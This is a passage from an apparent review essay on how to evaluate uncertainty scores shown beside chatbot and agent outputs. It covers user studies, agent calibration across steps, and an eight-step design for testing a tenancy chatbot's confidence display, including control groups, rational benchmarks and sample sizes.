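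With the step display, people checked less and more often said they had relied on the AI (74.3% of the time, compared with 67.5%), but they didn't agree with it more. They may have treated the diagram as a check, which would be a poor substitute for a search because the scores in it came from the model that wrote the answer. It is clearer that checking fell than by how much, because Villavicencio and colleagues also report that the same group clicked links for 12% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, which can't average 31.8%.

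The evidence that the word display increased agreement is weaker. The study compared three displays with the baseline on ten outcomes, not counting the final questionnaire. If the displays had no effect, one or two of those 30 comparisons would be expected to be significant at the 5% level by chance. Six were significant. Three of them concern checking with the step display and support one another, but none of the others supports the increase in agreement with the word display.

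The displays differed in how their scores were produced as well as in their level of detail. Word scores came from token probabilities, while the other two kinds came from asking the model to state numbers, and the step scores were then corrected. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that using one method throughout would have been ecologically invalid because each level of detail calls for its own methods. That is a good reason for a designer to compare each display together with its scoring method, but the comparison can't separate the effect of marking words from the effect of using token probabilities, which reflect doubt about phrasing as well as facts.

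The study also does not establish how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones, and eight questions would be too few to tell. Accuracy may have failed to improve because people ignored useful scores or because they followed useless ones.

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, a 2025 study of programmers, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues examined highlighting in code suggested by a model. The study suggests that the scores are part of the problem. Devic and colleagues conclude from it that UQ methods may need further changes before they help programmers with real tasks.

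### Choosing what to check

People can't check every claim in a long answer and don't try to. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people read long answers and mark whatever seemed doubtful. Exact dates, names and numbers made readers suspicious, and they looked these up on the web. They preferred to ask the model about vague passages, and didn't follow up on minor doubts.

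The researchers then built U-Lens, an interface that ranks doubtful words, sentences and relations between statements by how urgently they need checking. Selecting one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests what to do, such as searching for a source.

Eighteen regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26, tested U-Lens. They imagined that they were preparing background material for a group assignment and had to verify a model's text before passing it to a teammate, but could check only five items. Each person did this once with U-Lens and once with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same trained estimator to score sentences, so this comparison isolates the effect of presentation better than the one between words and steps does.

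| Measure | U-Lens | Sentence labels | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes | Yes |
| Checks spent on items without errors, out of five | 0.13 | 1.75 | Yes |
| Quality of the note to the teammate, 0 to 5 | 3.59 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Right judgments about the checked items | 72.5% | 62.5% | No |

U-Lens clearly helped people choose what to check. They used about 4.9 of their five checks on real errors, compared with 3.25 with the sentence labels. They were not reliably better at judging whether a chosen item was true, but the study was too small to rule out a useful gain. An average of 1.75 is impossible for 18 people making whole numbers of checks, but it and both percentages fit 16 people, so the logs probably leave out two participants. With 16 people, 72.5% and 62.5% would be 58 and 50 correct judgments out of 80.

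These measures don't show how many errors remained in the text the teammate would receive. Five well-chosen checks don't help the teammate if the reader becomes careless about the rest of the text. Thirteen participants said U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have taken for granted, but several worried about what it left unmarked, and one said they would never verify an unmarked sentence.

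The comparison also lacks a group without any uncertainty display, so it can't show whether U-Lens or sentence labels are better than plain text. Devic and colleagues ask that studies of uplift compare people who see a measure of uncertainty with people who get only the model's advice and with people who get no advice. Of the experiments here, only the one by Kapoor and colleagues included both of these comparison groups.

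### How the experiments differ from ordinary use

People who answer a stranger's medical questions for a few dollars may not experience the task as researchers assume, so these studies may not meet Bronfenbrenner's definition of ecological validity. The results still have some value, but several features of the studies bias them in particular directions.

Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately made half of the answers wrong. On the exam questions that Steyvers and colleagues selected, GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time and PaLM 2 was right 50% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues initially used GPT-3.5 answers that an earlier team had selected to be good in some subjects, and found that people overwhelmingly, and sensibly, accepted them. The researchers then switched to a weaker model to see more varied behaviour.

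A high error rate makes displays that raise agreement look worse than they would in ordinary use, and displays that raise doubt look better. If a share r of the model's answers is right, people's accuracy on yes-or-no questions is:

Accuracy = r × agreement with right answers + (1 − r) × (1 − agreement with wrong answers)

The next table applies this to the agreement rates that Villavicencio and colleagues measured:

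| Display | Accuracy if 50% of answers are right | Accuracy if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 66% | 79% |
| Whole answer | 61% | 73% |
| Steps | 65% | 79% |
| Words | 66% | 84% |

If people reacted to word marking in the same way but the model were more reliable, the marking would raise accuracy by almost five points instead of not at all. Out of 1,000 answers, people would accept about 53 more right ones and about 6 more wrong ones. Accuracy would still be a poor guide to whether the display was good for patients, because the display would make things worse if acting on a wrong answer were more than about nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The agreement rates would probably change, though, because people would notice that the model was usually right.

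Answers written in advance give every participant the same material, but participants can't ask the model follow-up questions. Someone who sees a warning beside a vague sentence would often ask the model what it meant. A study without that option may underestimate how much a warning helps, and it can't show how often the model argues for a wrong answer when questioned. U-Lens participants could consult the original model or a different one, and one participant avoided the original because it might insist that it was right.

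The choice of participants probably also hides some of the benefit. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded people with medical jobs and chose questions that most laypeople couldn't answer, even with a search engine. One participant reported careful web searches and high confidence but got only half the questions right. A nurse who saw the same warning might recognize the error immediately, but might also have caught it without the warning, so the benefit for experts could be larger or smaller than for laypeople.

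Participants also had less reason than real users to care about the questions. A person with a worrying symptom knows their own history and has a motive to keep looking. The tenant has photographs of the carpet and a deposit to lose. Studies that give people someone else's problem leave out this private knowledge, which could make a warning either more useful or unnecessary. The handoff task for U-Lens is closer to ordinary use, since many participants were students, who might well prepare material for a group assignment.

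The study's design could have biased checking in either direction. Participants earned 12 dollars an hour, or about 4.76 dollars for the average session on medical questions, and the paper mentions no bonus for right answers. People paid for their time have little reason to check thoroughly, so they may welcome a diagram that seems to make checking unnecessary. The step display could therefore have reduced checking more than it would among patients. But the search panel was always on the screen, and the researchers asked after each question which sources people had used. Both probably led every group to check more than a chatbot's users normally do.

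Kapoor and colleagues gave people a stronger motive by offering a bonus of up to 10 dollars for right answers, on top of base pay of about 4.50 dollars for half an hour, although everyone ultimately received the bonus. The offer rewarded every right answer equally, so it didn't recreate a decision in which one mistake does much more harm than all the others, which is when a confidence score should matter most.

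All of these experiments also took place in a single session. People may pay less attention to a display after a month of daily use, so one session can exaggerate its effect. One session can also understate how much people would eventually learn about a score. Kapoor and colleagues gave feedback after every question, which let people learn how reliable the model was even without scores. They argue that scores might matter more in practice, where users often don't find out whether an answer was right. But the feedback also taught people how far to believe the scores, and the tenant wouldn't get that feedback.

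The concern that people will stop reading unmarked text is the hardest to study in one session. Someone who has used U-Lens only twice still remembers reading whole answers without it. After 200 answers in which nearly every marked item was a real error, they might read only the marked items and pass on to the teammate the first serious error that the system failed to mark.

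## When the model acts for the user

The people in those studies read an answer and then decided what to do. An agent, meaning a language model that can use tools such as a browser or an email account, takes many of the actions itself. If the tenant tells an agent "Get my deposit back", it might search her email for photographs of the carpet, look up the rules, write to the landlord and submit a claim to the arbitration service. She still has decisions to make, but they are different ones:

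| Decision | When | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to delegate | Before the agent starts | The chance that the finished task will succeed |
| When the agent should ask her | While it works | Whether her answer would change the result |
| What to approve | Before a step such as submitting the claim | Whether the step is right, and whether anyone can undo it |
| How much to check | After it finishes | Which parts are most likely to be wrong |

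In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. A second agent, running on the same model, estimated the chance of success before, during and after the first agent's work.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
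|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three were far too confident in the finished work. Reading the finished fix didn't help them separate good fixes from bad ones and may have made them slightly worse at it, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Doubt during the work didn't predict failure any better. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly further in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed.

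Telling the second agent to look for bugs helped. If a user checked only the fixes with estimates below 70%, 72% of the failed fixes would go unchecked after an ordinary review, compared with 45% after a bug hunt. The bug hunt cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

### From one step to fifty

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, argue that UQ research should move to realistic interactive agents, because most of it still concerns single questions. The obvious shortcut is to score each step as if it were a single answer and multiply the scores. Suppose that each step is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, and that one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing 50 steps is then:

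0.98⁵⁰ = 0.364, or about 36%

Halving the error rate to 1% per step would raise the chance of success to 61%, and reaching 90% would require each step to be right about 99.8% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Here are three invented agents whose steps are all right 98% of the time:

| How the errors fall | Tasks with no errors in 50 steps |
|---|---|
| Independently | 36% |
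| At every step of 2% of tasks, and never in the others | 98% |
| Exactly once in every task | 0% |

A confidence of 0.98 at every step would be perfectly calibrated for all three. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) proves with a two-step example that calibration at each step does not imply calibration for the whole task.

Real errors tend to persist. If the agent copies the landlord's address wrongly, the mistake goes into the letter and then into the claim. Earlier mistakes can also make new, unrelated ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free after 15 turns. When the researchers inserted more errors into the record of earlier turns,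 models made more mistakes on later turns. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect.

When errors cluster in the same runs, more of the other runs are error-free, so multiplying step accuracies underestimates the probability of an error-free run. Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent had up to 50 steps to finish a chore. For Qwen3.5-9B, the product of the step accuracies was 0.49 after 20 steps, but the actual probability of having made no wrong step was 0.62.

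Agents also repair some mistakes. An agent that corrected half of its errors without using extra steps would have an effective error rate of 1% instead of 2%. In ALFWorld, however, repairs took many extra steps. After Qwen's first error, the remaining route to the goal returned to its earlier length in 60% of runs, but only 10% of the runs with an error succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the extra steps. Difficult chores probably also caused both more errors and more failures.

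Multiplying a model's stated confidences also compounds its overconfidence. In one experiment, a model answered chains of four mathematics questions. The product of its stated confidences was 84% on average, the product of its actual accuracies was 37%, and it got 42% of the chains entirely right. Overconfidence therefore caused a much larger error than the assumption of independence did.

Methods based on agreement between samples are also harder to use. Drawing ten samples at each of 50 steps takes 500 generations. Comparing the text of two actions doesn't show whether they agree, because different database queries can return the same result and the same request can return different results on different days. A developer also can't rerun a whole task ten times if each run sends the landlord a letter.

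### Doubt about the instruction, the world and the result

The tenant's agent may be unsure what she wants. She might insist on the full 500 euros or accept 400 to avoid a dispute, and only she can settle that. The agent may also be unsure about facts it can check again, such as whether the landlord has already replied or whether the claim form is out of date. Even with a clear instruction and correct information, it may have filled in the form badly, and if that is in doubt, someone needs to check the form.

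The usual split into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty fits these responses poorly. In a position paper on uncertainty in language model agents, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue that the split loses its meaning once a system can ask questions. As with the nasal swab in the flu example, doubt about whether the tenant signed an inventory is aleatoric given the conversation so far, but epistemic if the agent can ask her. Following earlier work in engineering, they conclude that the label depends on whether the agent intends to ask.

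They also show that researchers disagree about the terms in much simpler cases. If a coin always lands on the same side but nobody knows which, there are two possible explanations. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining explanations, but close to zero if it depends on how many remain.

Kirchhof and colleagues want agents to detect what the user has left out, ask about it, and explain any remaining doubt in words instead of reporting two numbers. They accept that the old terms are still useful for training models, and that numbers suit software that has to apply a threshold. Their criticism of fixed labels is convincing, but the tenant still needs to know whether more information would help and who has it.

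Lin and colleagues keep the two classical kinds of uncertainty in their taxonomy and add three sources specific to agents: tools and surroundings, errors accumulated from earlier steps, and messages from other agents. They also sort methods by how each estimates or uses uncertainty and by the stage of the task at which it applies. Of the 120 papers they classified, 18 applied sampling to document retrieval, which was the most common combination. Only one paper applied verbalized confidence to tool use, and none applied it to planning.

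### Calibration at every step

In their evaluation protocol, the agent estimates at every step the probability that the whole task will succeed, and the researchers later compare each estimate with the outcome. Trajectory-Checkpoint Expected Calibration Error (TC-ECE) is ordinary ECE calculated over all these estimates pooled. Because a single figure can hide changes during a run, the researchers also report the gap at each step between the estimates and task success. They then compare the agent's estimates with those of a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken.

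In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions from HotpotQA by looking up articles, with a limit of six steps. TC-ECE was 0.125, an average that conceals errors in opposite directions:

| Step | Runs that reached it | Average stated chance of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% |
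| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% |

The model was underconfident at the start and severely overconfident in the few long runs, which were mostly the ones going badly. A correction fitted to all steps together reduced TC-ECE to 0.028, but the model remained overconfident at late steps. A developer who looked only at the corrected TC-ECE would think the problem was solved.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly (72%), but its TC-ECE was 0.248 and it was overconfident at every step. Its estimates still separated successful from failed runs better than the step count did. In ALFWorld, the step count was much better:

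| Model in ALFWorld | Tasks completed | TC-ECE of stated estimates | AUROC of stated estimates | AUROC of step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | 0.209 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 0.650 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

Llama's estimates were misleading, because higher confidence went with failure. Correcting them brought TC-ECE below 0.001, but only by making them nearly constant, which is like writing 0.6 beside every answer in the first section's example.

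These ALFWorld models are small, and the researchers tested a leading model only on the short task, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current agents. The comparison with a step count is still worth copying because it takes almost no extra work. A step count works in ALFWorld because failing runs take more steps, but it would not warn the tenant about an agent that submits a faulty claim at step five.

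### When the agent picks the wrong thing

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses a puzzle to study doubt about instructions. A person who can see the finished pattern tells a model which pieces to place, and the model chooses from 24 similar-looking pieces that the person can't see. A description such as "the pink spiral piece" may therefore fit two of them.

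The researchers asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 how likely each piece was to be the intended one. The models' uncertainty rose when instructions became vaguer. It hardly rose when the researchers added lookalike pieces, although errors increased from 19% to 50%. A model often moved most of its confidence to one wrong piece instead of dividing it among the lookalikes. When given images of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. RiskEval's models also rarely abstained, but they were answering exam questions, whereas here a person was available to answer the model's questions.

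In a second study, 210 people in the UK judged recorded moves by GPT-4.1. Each person saw one of five versions and either accepted a move or intervened by undoing it, asking for an explanation or giving a clearer instruction.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
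| The same, with a warning on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with a warning whenever the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

The exact description needs no uncertainty estimate, and it reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without making people reject more correct ones. An agent could give the tenant the same chance to spot a mistake by writing "I attached the photograph of the hall carpet" instead of "I attached the photograph".

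The well-aimed warnings are not available in practice, because the researchers used the correct answers to place them. Warnings based on the model's own uncertainty did more harm than good. For every 100 moves, they led people to stop about four more wrong moves than the description alone did, and to interrupt about seven more right ones. About 36% of the moves were right. If 90% were right and people reacted the same way, the warnings would stop fewer than one extra wrong move per 100 moves and cause about 17 extra interruptions of right ones.

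The study was a hard test for the warnings because the model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.5 on the moves used, so the warnings were no better targeted than random ones. Participants also judged recordings, so intervening didn't change what happened. In a live task, a needless question takes time, and a good one can prevent later mistakes.

### What a realistic test would measure

The right moment to interrupt depends on more than the risk of error. Lin and colleagues adopt a measure called intervention advantage, which is the expected result of stepping in now minus the expected result of letting the agent continue. Suppose each of the steps below has a 20% chance of being wrong, and answering a question takes time that the tenant values at 5 euros:

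| Next step | Loss if it is wrong | Chance that asking her fixes a mistake | Average loss avoided | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft letter | 10 euros | 50% | 1 euro | −4 euros |
| Submit a claim that she can't amend | 500 euros | 50% | 50 euros | 45 euros |
| Submit a claim that relies on a rule she doesn't know | 500 euros | 0% | 0 euros | −5 euros |

A threshold on risk would treat all three steps alike. A realistic test would record whether anyone caught an error before the step took effect, how often the agent interrupted when it was right, and how many minutes the user spent answering, approving and checking. It would also put a cost on wrong steps that nobody could undo. Existing tests cover little of this:

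| Test | Errors caught in time | Needless interruptions | User's time | Cost of irreversible steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | Only by applying a threshold afterwards | Only by applying a threshold afterwards | No | No |
| Lin and colleagues | No, but they show how estimates change during a run | No | No | No |
| Poelitz and colleagues | As intentions | As intentions | No | No |

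Lin and colleagues also list 23 existing benchmarks and other evaluation resources. ToolEmu, which tests for risky actions in an emulated environment, comes closest to the last column. Another tests whether robots hold back when they are physically uncertain. They list no measure of the user's time for any of the 23.

Agent benchmarks are still arguably more realistic than question answering. Many programming tasks come from problems that people reported in real software, so somebody wanted the result. A program can check the repaired code by running it, which avoids the problems of comparing a long answer with a key. In ALFWorld, the simulator can also check individual steps. For someone deciding whether to delegate a whole task, the success rate on similar tasks is the most useful single figure.

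But an automatic check usually leaves out the person who delegates. The benchmark's developers have already fixed the goal, so the agent rarely needs to ask what anyone meant, and a failed run has no consequences for anyone. Such benchmarks improve the materials, and sometimes the context, but not the human response, which is the third thing Liao and Xiao ask a test to match. Some benchmarks, such as τ-bench, include conversations with a user, but τ-bench's listed measures are success and consistency between runs.

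Suppose two agents each handle 100 deposit claims of 500 euros and succeed with 80. The first returns the other 20 unfinished, and those tenants each spend an hour completing the form. The second submits the other 20 with errors that nobody can correct, and those tenants lose a total of 10,000 euros. An automatic success check would give both agents 80%.

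## Building an evaluation around a real decision

To count what failures like these cost the tenants, an evaluation has to start with the tenants' decision and work back to the questions, the labels and the metric. Suppose that a tenancy service wants to know whether to show a confidence score beside its chatbot's answers. Its developer could work through eight steps:

1. Name the user and the decision.
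2. List the actions open to that user.
3. Get the costs from the people who bear them.
4. Sample real questions.
5. Settle how to judge outcomes.
6. Choose the display.
7. Choose the groups to compare.
8. Fix the analysis before collecting any data.

### From the tenant to the test questions

A study needs a more specific group of users than "people with legal questions", such as tenants whose landlord has kept a deposit and who must decide whether to act on a chatbot's answer. A housing adviser who uses the same chatbot to draft letters would spot different mistakes, so her use of it needs a separate evaluation.

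The tenant can act on the answer, pay an adviser 20 euros to check it, look up the rule herself, ask the chatbot another question, or drop her claim. A study that only lets people accept or reject an answer can't detect dropped claims. These may be the worst effect of a low score, because a tenant with a good case might give up when the chatbot seems unsure. Interviews with tenants and advisers can reveal options the developer hasn't thought of.

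Few tenants could say how much a wrong answer would cost them, but the developer can ask a tenant whether she would pay 20 euros to check an answer that had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and whether she would still pay if the chance were one in twenty. If she says yes to the first and no to the second, her decision threshold is between 0.80 and 0.95, so a mistake would cost her between 100 and 400 euros. Mistakes also affect other people, such as an adviser who gets more calls or a landlord who faces an unfounded claim. The developer should keep the full range of costs, because a score that helps at one cost may be useless at another.

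The test questions should be a random sample of whole conversations from the service's records, with spelling mistakes and missing facts left in. Eviction questions are rare but serious, so the developer can include more of them and weight the results to correct for this. If they make up 5% of real questions and 30% of the test, each eviction question gets a weight of 5/30 in the overall average and every other question gets 95/70. A new version of the chatbot may ask for something that isn't in the recorded conversation, such as where the tenant lives, so participants need a case file with the facts the tenant knew to be able to answer for her.

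Two housing advisers who can't see the scores could judge whether each answer would have led the tenant to take the right step, with a third settling disagreements. Using the actual result of each dispute would be more realistic, but disputes take months and their results depend partly on luck. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers should judge a choice by the information the person had. Taking an umbrella when rain is likely is a good decision even if the day stays dry. Similarly, if 10% of the answers scored 0.9 are wrong and a mistake costs 100 euros, the study can charge 10 euros for acting on any of them. This removes luck from the results, but the developer needs enough marked answers to know the error rate at each score.

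### How journalists helped design a benchmark

Professionals can supply much of what these steps require. For *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025) held a one-day workshop with 23 people who work in or study journalism, including reporters, engineers, managers and professors. A survey beforehand helped the researchers choose six uses of AI, such as summarization and fact checking, and six values, including confidence and uncertainty. Groups of three or four then discussed how they would test a model for each.

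Participants' answers depended on who would use the output. Length and engagement matter for a summary that readers see, while a reporter who uses a summary for research cares more about bias and sources. Some participants wanted a standard benchmark for the whole industry, but many preferred a "cookbook" that newsrooms could adapt. One group pointed out that competition from outlets that make bolder claims gives newsrooms a reason to overstate their confidence.

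Li, Hagar and colleagues built a prototype cookbook of three notebooks, documents that combine explanations with code users can run and change. Each tests how well models extract information from the records behind a published investigation. For one investigation, the researchers tested uncertainty by comparing the model's responses with entries that a person had marked "unsure" during the original reporting.

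These labels are valuable because they record doubt that arose in real work. But a model shouldn't always express uncertainty in the same places as a reporter. It may misread a scanned page that she can read easily, and it should express uncertainty there. The comparison also doesn't show whether reporters would make fewer mistakes if they saw the model's uncertainty. The cookbook covers the task, the data and the marking of answers, but it doesn't include a test of the person who makes the decision.

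### Four groups to compare

The developer should test the version of the display that the service would release, since each additional version needs its own group of participants. The display's wording must also make clear whether the number refers to the whole answer or only to its main claim.

The next table shows invented results for four groups. Each decision has 100 euros at stake and a check costs 20 euros. As in the earlier example, 70% of the chatbot's answers are right, with 90% right in one half and 50% in the other.

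| Group | What participants see | Average cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No model | The case file and ordinary sources | 26 euros |
| Answer only | The chatbot's answer as well | 22 euros |
| Constant score | The answer, with "70%" every time | 21 euros |
| Real score | The answer, with "90%" or "50%" | 18 euros |

Each comparison between groups answers a different question:

| Comparison | Saving | What it identifies |
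|---|---|---|
| No model and answer only | 4 euros | The value of the chatbot's advice |
| Answer only and real score | 4 euros | The uplift from showing the score |
| Answer only and constant score | 1 euro | The effect of a general reminder to be careful |
| Constant score and real score | 3 euros | The value of knowing which answers are doubtful |

Devic and colleagues ask for all of these groups except the one with a constant score. Without that group, the developer would attribute the whole 4-euro saving to the real score, even though a permanent notice saying "check important answers" might save 1 euro by itself.

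Another uninformative control shuffles the real scores among the answers. The display looks the same, but the shuffled scores can mislead people. Anyone who acted on every answer marked 90% and checked the rest would pay 25 euros on average, more than the answer-only group pays. Comparing real scores with shuffled ones would then exaggerate the benefit of real scores. A constant 70% avoids this problem because it is accurate, and if all groups learn at the start that 70% of answers are right, it only reminds people of that.

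An experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, reanalysed in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), shows why such a control matters. Participants who saw an AI's verdict with words highlighted at random did better than those who saw the verdict alone. The AI was consistently more accurate than the participants, so even meaningless highlighting could help if it made them accept more verdicts.

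Studies that compare people's judgments before and after they see AI advice need a control group that reassesses without AI, because a second look alone may change people's minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, and their classification changed in 9.7%. No group reassessed the mammograms without AI, so the rise in confidence may have come from the second look rather than the AI.

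### What a rational user would have done

The savings don't show whether 18 euros is a good result. To find out, Hullman, Hartline, Guo and others compare participants with an imaginary rational user who faces the same decisions with the same information. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, define two points of comparison:

- The rational baseline is the best average result for someone who knows the costs and the overall accuracy but doesn't look at individual scores. Acting on every answer costs 30 euros and checking every answer costs 20, so the baseline is 20 euros.
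- The rational benchmark is the best average result for someone who also uses the scores. Acting on answers marked 90% costs 10 euros and checking the others costs 20, so the benchmark is 15 euros.

The scores are therefore worth up to 5 euros per decision. The real-score group paid 18 euros, 2 euros less than the baseline, so it got 40% of that value. If it had paid 21 euros, it would still have beaten the answer-only group, but its costs alone wouldn't prove that anyone had used the scores, since checking everything costs less.

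The benchmark also separates a poor score from poor use of a good one:

| Scores shown | Baseline | Benchmark | Participants' cost | What to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 50% | 20 euros | 15 euros | 18 euros | The way people use the score |
| 75% or 65% | 20 euros | 20 euros | 20 euros | The score itself |

In the second row, the participants did as well as anyone could with the scores. Both scores are below the threshold of 0.8, so even a rational user would check every answer. A better display wouldn't help at these stakes.

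Guo and colleagues divide the loss from poor use into two parts. Their method is for people choosing between their own judgment and an AI's, but it also works for choosing between acting and checking. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, the real-score group acted on 35 of the 50 marked 90% and 5 of the 50 marked 50%, which gives its average cost of 18 euros per decision. A rational user who also acted on 40 answers would choose only those marked 90%, at an average cost of 16 euros. The group therefore lost 1 euro per decision by acting too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 2 euros by acting on some answers marked 50% instead of others marked 90%, which they call discrimination loss.

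The distinction changes what a developer should do. In an experiment with questions from a law school admission test, the original researchers suspected that explanations made people rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the experiment and found that people did rely on it too often, but that this hurt their performance very little. Following the AI on the wrong questions hurt it much more, so telling people to trust the AI less would barely have helped.

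The developer can learn more by asking participants how likely each answer is to be right before they decide whether to check it. If they say 75% when the display shows 90%, and 50% when it shows 50%, they can tell the answers apart. But because 75% is below the threshold, they still check every answer and lose the full 5 euros. A better explanation of the numbers might fix this. If they say 70% in both cases, the display has not conveyed the difference.

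The 15-euro benchmark applies to a user who knows only the score. A real tenant also has photographs of the carpet, so she might do better. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes measuring how much a signal adds to what people already know. It found that people's results improved more with AI models that added more new information. Estimating the best possible result is harder when every case is a unique text, because the researcher can't observe how often an answer to exactly that question is right. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate upper and lower limits for that result, grouping similar cases to get the lower one.

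### What participants need to know

Researchers can blame participants for a bad decision only if they had enough information to make a good one. Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of decisions made with AI. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those studies gave at least one group of participants enough information. In the tenancy study, every participant should learn what each action costs, how often the chatbot is right and what the score means.

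These instructions make the study less like ordinary use, because nobody normally tells the tenant how often the chatbot is right. The developer could therefore first run a controlled study to test whether people can use the score, and then a field trial to test whether the service's own users actually do.

Participants also need a reason to look at the score. Wu, Guo and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which people use a weather forecast to decide whether to salt a car park. Under its payment scheme, a rational participant would earn 92.0 cents per decision without the forecast and 94.3 cents with it. Few people would study the forecast for an extra 2.3 cents. If the tenancy study paid 1 euro per question minus 1 cent for every euro of cost, using the scores perfectly would raise expected pay only from 80 to 85 cents. The developer can calculate this before recruiting anyone.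 Hullman and colleagues also recommend using the same costs to pay participants and to analyse their decisions, since otherwise participants and researchers would judge decisions by different standards.

### How many people the study needs

Suppose the developer wants to detect a rise in correct decisions from 60% to 65%. At the usual 5% significance level, and with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size), the number of independent decisions needed in each group is:

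n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.60)² ≈ 1,470

If each person makes eight decisions, those decisions aren't independent, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. With a correlation of 0.1 between one person's decisions, the study needs 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7 times as many decisions as it would if they were all independent. Each group then needs about 2,500 decisions from about 310 people, so the four groups need roughly 1,250 people in total.

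Published studies are much smaller. Villavicencio and colleagues, who tested ways of marking uncertainty in medical answers, calculated beforehand that they needed 45 people per group. But they planned for a doubling of the odds of a given response, such as a rise in its probability from 60% to 75%. Trials with physicians are similar in size. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* had 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, who completed 556 case evaluations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians each evaluated six written cases.

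The next table applies the same assumptions to these studies and to the experiment by Kapoor and colleagues. It counts every decision as right or wrong, uses a baseline of 60% correct, and assumes that the 72 physicians formed two equal groups.

| Study | People per group | Decisions per person | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villavicencio and colleagues | 48 | 8 | 12 points |
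| Kapoor and colleagues | About 20 | 60 | 14 points |
| Nephrology trial | 44 and 53 | About 6 | 14 points |
| Qazi and colleagues | 36 | 6 | 15 points |

A small study can miss an improvement that would matter to a service with thousands of users. For example, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* tested 50 physicians and found that those with access to a language model scored 2 percentage points higher than those without. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4 points lower to 8 points higher, so the tool might have slightly lowered scores or raised them enough to justify using it.

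The study would need fewer people if each person saw some answers with scores and some without, because each person would then serve as their own comparison. If each person made four decisions with scores and four without, about 330 people could replace two groups of 310. But people who have seen a few low scores may become more suspicious of all the chatbot's answers, including those without scores.

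Adding people doesn't make up for having too few questions. If a thousand people all answer the same eight questions, they provide good evidence about those eight but little about others. Brunswik saw the same problem in studies with many participants and few situations. With 10,000 decisions, the tenancy study could use 400 questions and still have 25 people answer each one.

Before the study starts, the developer should write down the main comparison, the main outcome, the number of participants and the rules for excluding people. Here the main comparison would be between constant and real scores, and the main outcome average cost. If all four comparisons counted equally and the developer divided the 5% error rate among them, each group would need about 440 people instead of 310. Exclusion rules can affect a large share of the data. Villavicencio and colleagues, for example, excluded 30%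 of recruits. A researcher who chose such a rule after seeing the results could change the findings, even unintentionally.

### Tests with clinicians, lawyers and programmers

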